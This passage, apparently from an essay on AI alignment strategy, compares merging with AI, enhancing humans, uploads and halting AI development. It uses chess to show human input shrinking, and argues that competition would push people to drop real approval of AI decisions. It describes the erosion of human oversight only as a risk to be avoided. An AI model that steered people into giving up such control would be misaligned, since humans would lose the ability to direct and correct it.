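Advocates of merger want people to use the machines' speed rather than match it. Chess players have already tried a simple version of this. In 1998 Garry Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer, the kind of match Vinge had wanted. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a tournament that was also open to grandmasters with computers. For some years a human and a machine together could beat either alone. Then the programs became so strong that a human partner could add almost nothing and was likely to make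 the play worse by overruling them.

The same could happen inside a merged mind. Suppose a woman and her AI system contribute equally to their joint thinking in the first year, and the system's contribution then doubles every year while hers stays the same. Seven years later, she would contribute less than 1% of the thinking.

A person who merged with an AI might still be in charge even if the AI did most of the work, just as a factory owner decides what the factory makes while doing little of the work herself. But she would stay in charge only as long as the merged system did what she wanted, and it would do so reliably only if its makers had aligned the AI part. Merger therefore can't replace alignment, and at best would let people share in the benefits of AI once it is trustworthy.

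She would also slow the system down. If the system took six minutes to prepare a decision and she took an hour to approve it, a rival without the approval step would act eleven times as fast. Her employer would press her to approve more decisions in advance, much as Bostrom's uploads outsourced one faculty after another. Laws could require real human approval, but they would have to apply to every serious competitor.

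### What each strategy needs

| Strategy | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Raise enhanced children while AI development continues | AI stalls for at least 25 years without anyone stopping it |
| Halt AI, then enhance people | Governments enforce the halt for decades, enhancement goes far beyond present gains, and enough of the enhanced choose to work on alignment |
| Merge with AI | Safe implants that improve thinking arrive in time, the AI is already aligned, and people keep the important decisions |
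| Make human uploads first | A halt or slowdown leaves time to copy a human brain, and the copies stay sane and honest as they alter one another |
| Build aligned AI first, then enhance people | Present-day people can solve alignment, perhaps with AI's help, and the machines let everyone choose |

The first strategy looks hopeless unless AI progress stops on its own fairly soon. The second and fourth need nearly the same political achievement as Plan A. The main difference is that enhanced humans would do the alignment research instead of closely guarded AIs. Such humans would be easier to trust, but they don't exist yet.

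A long halt would also hurt the people transhumanists originally wanted to help. At today's rate, about 1.5 billion people would die in the 25 years it takes one generation of selected children to grow up. Research on ageing could continue during the halt, and narrow AI tools for biology might speed it up. If that research failed, the children might still become posthuman, but most of the adults who had waited for them to solve alignment would be dead or too old to join them.
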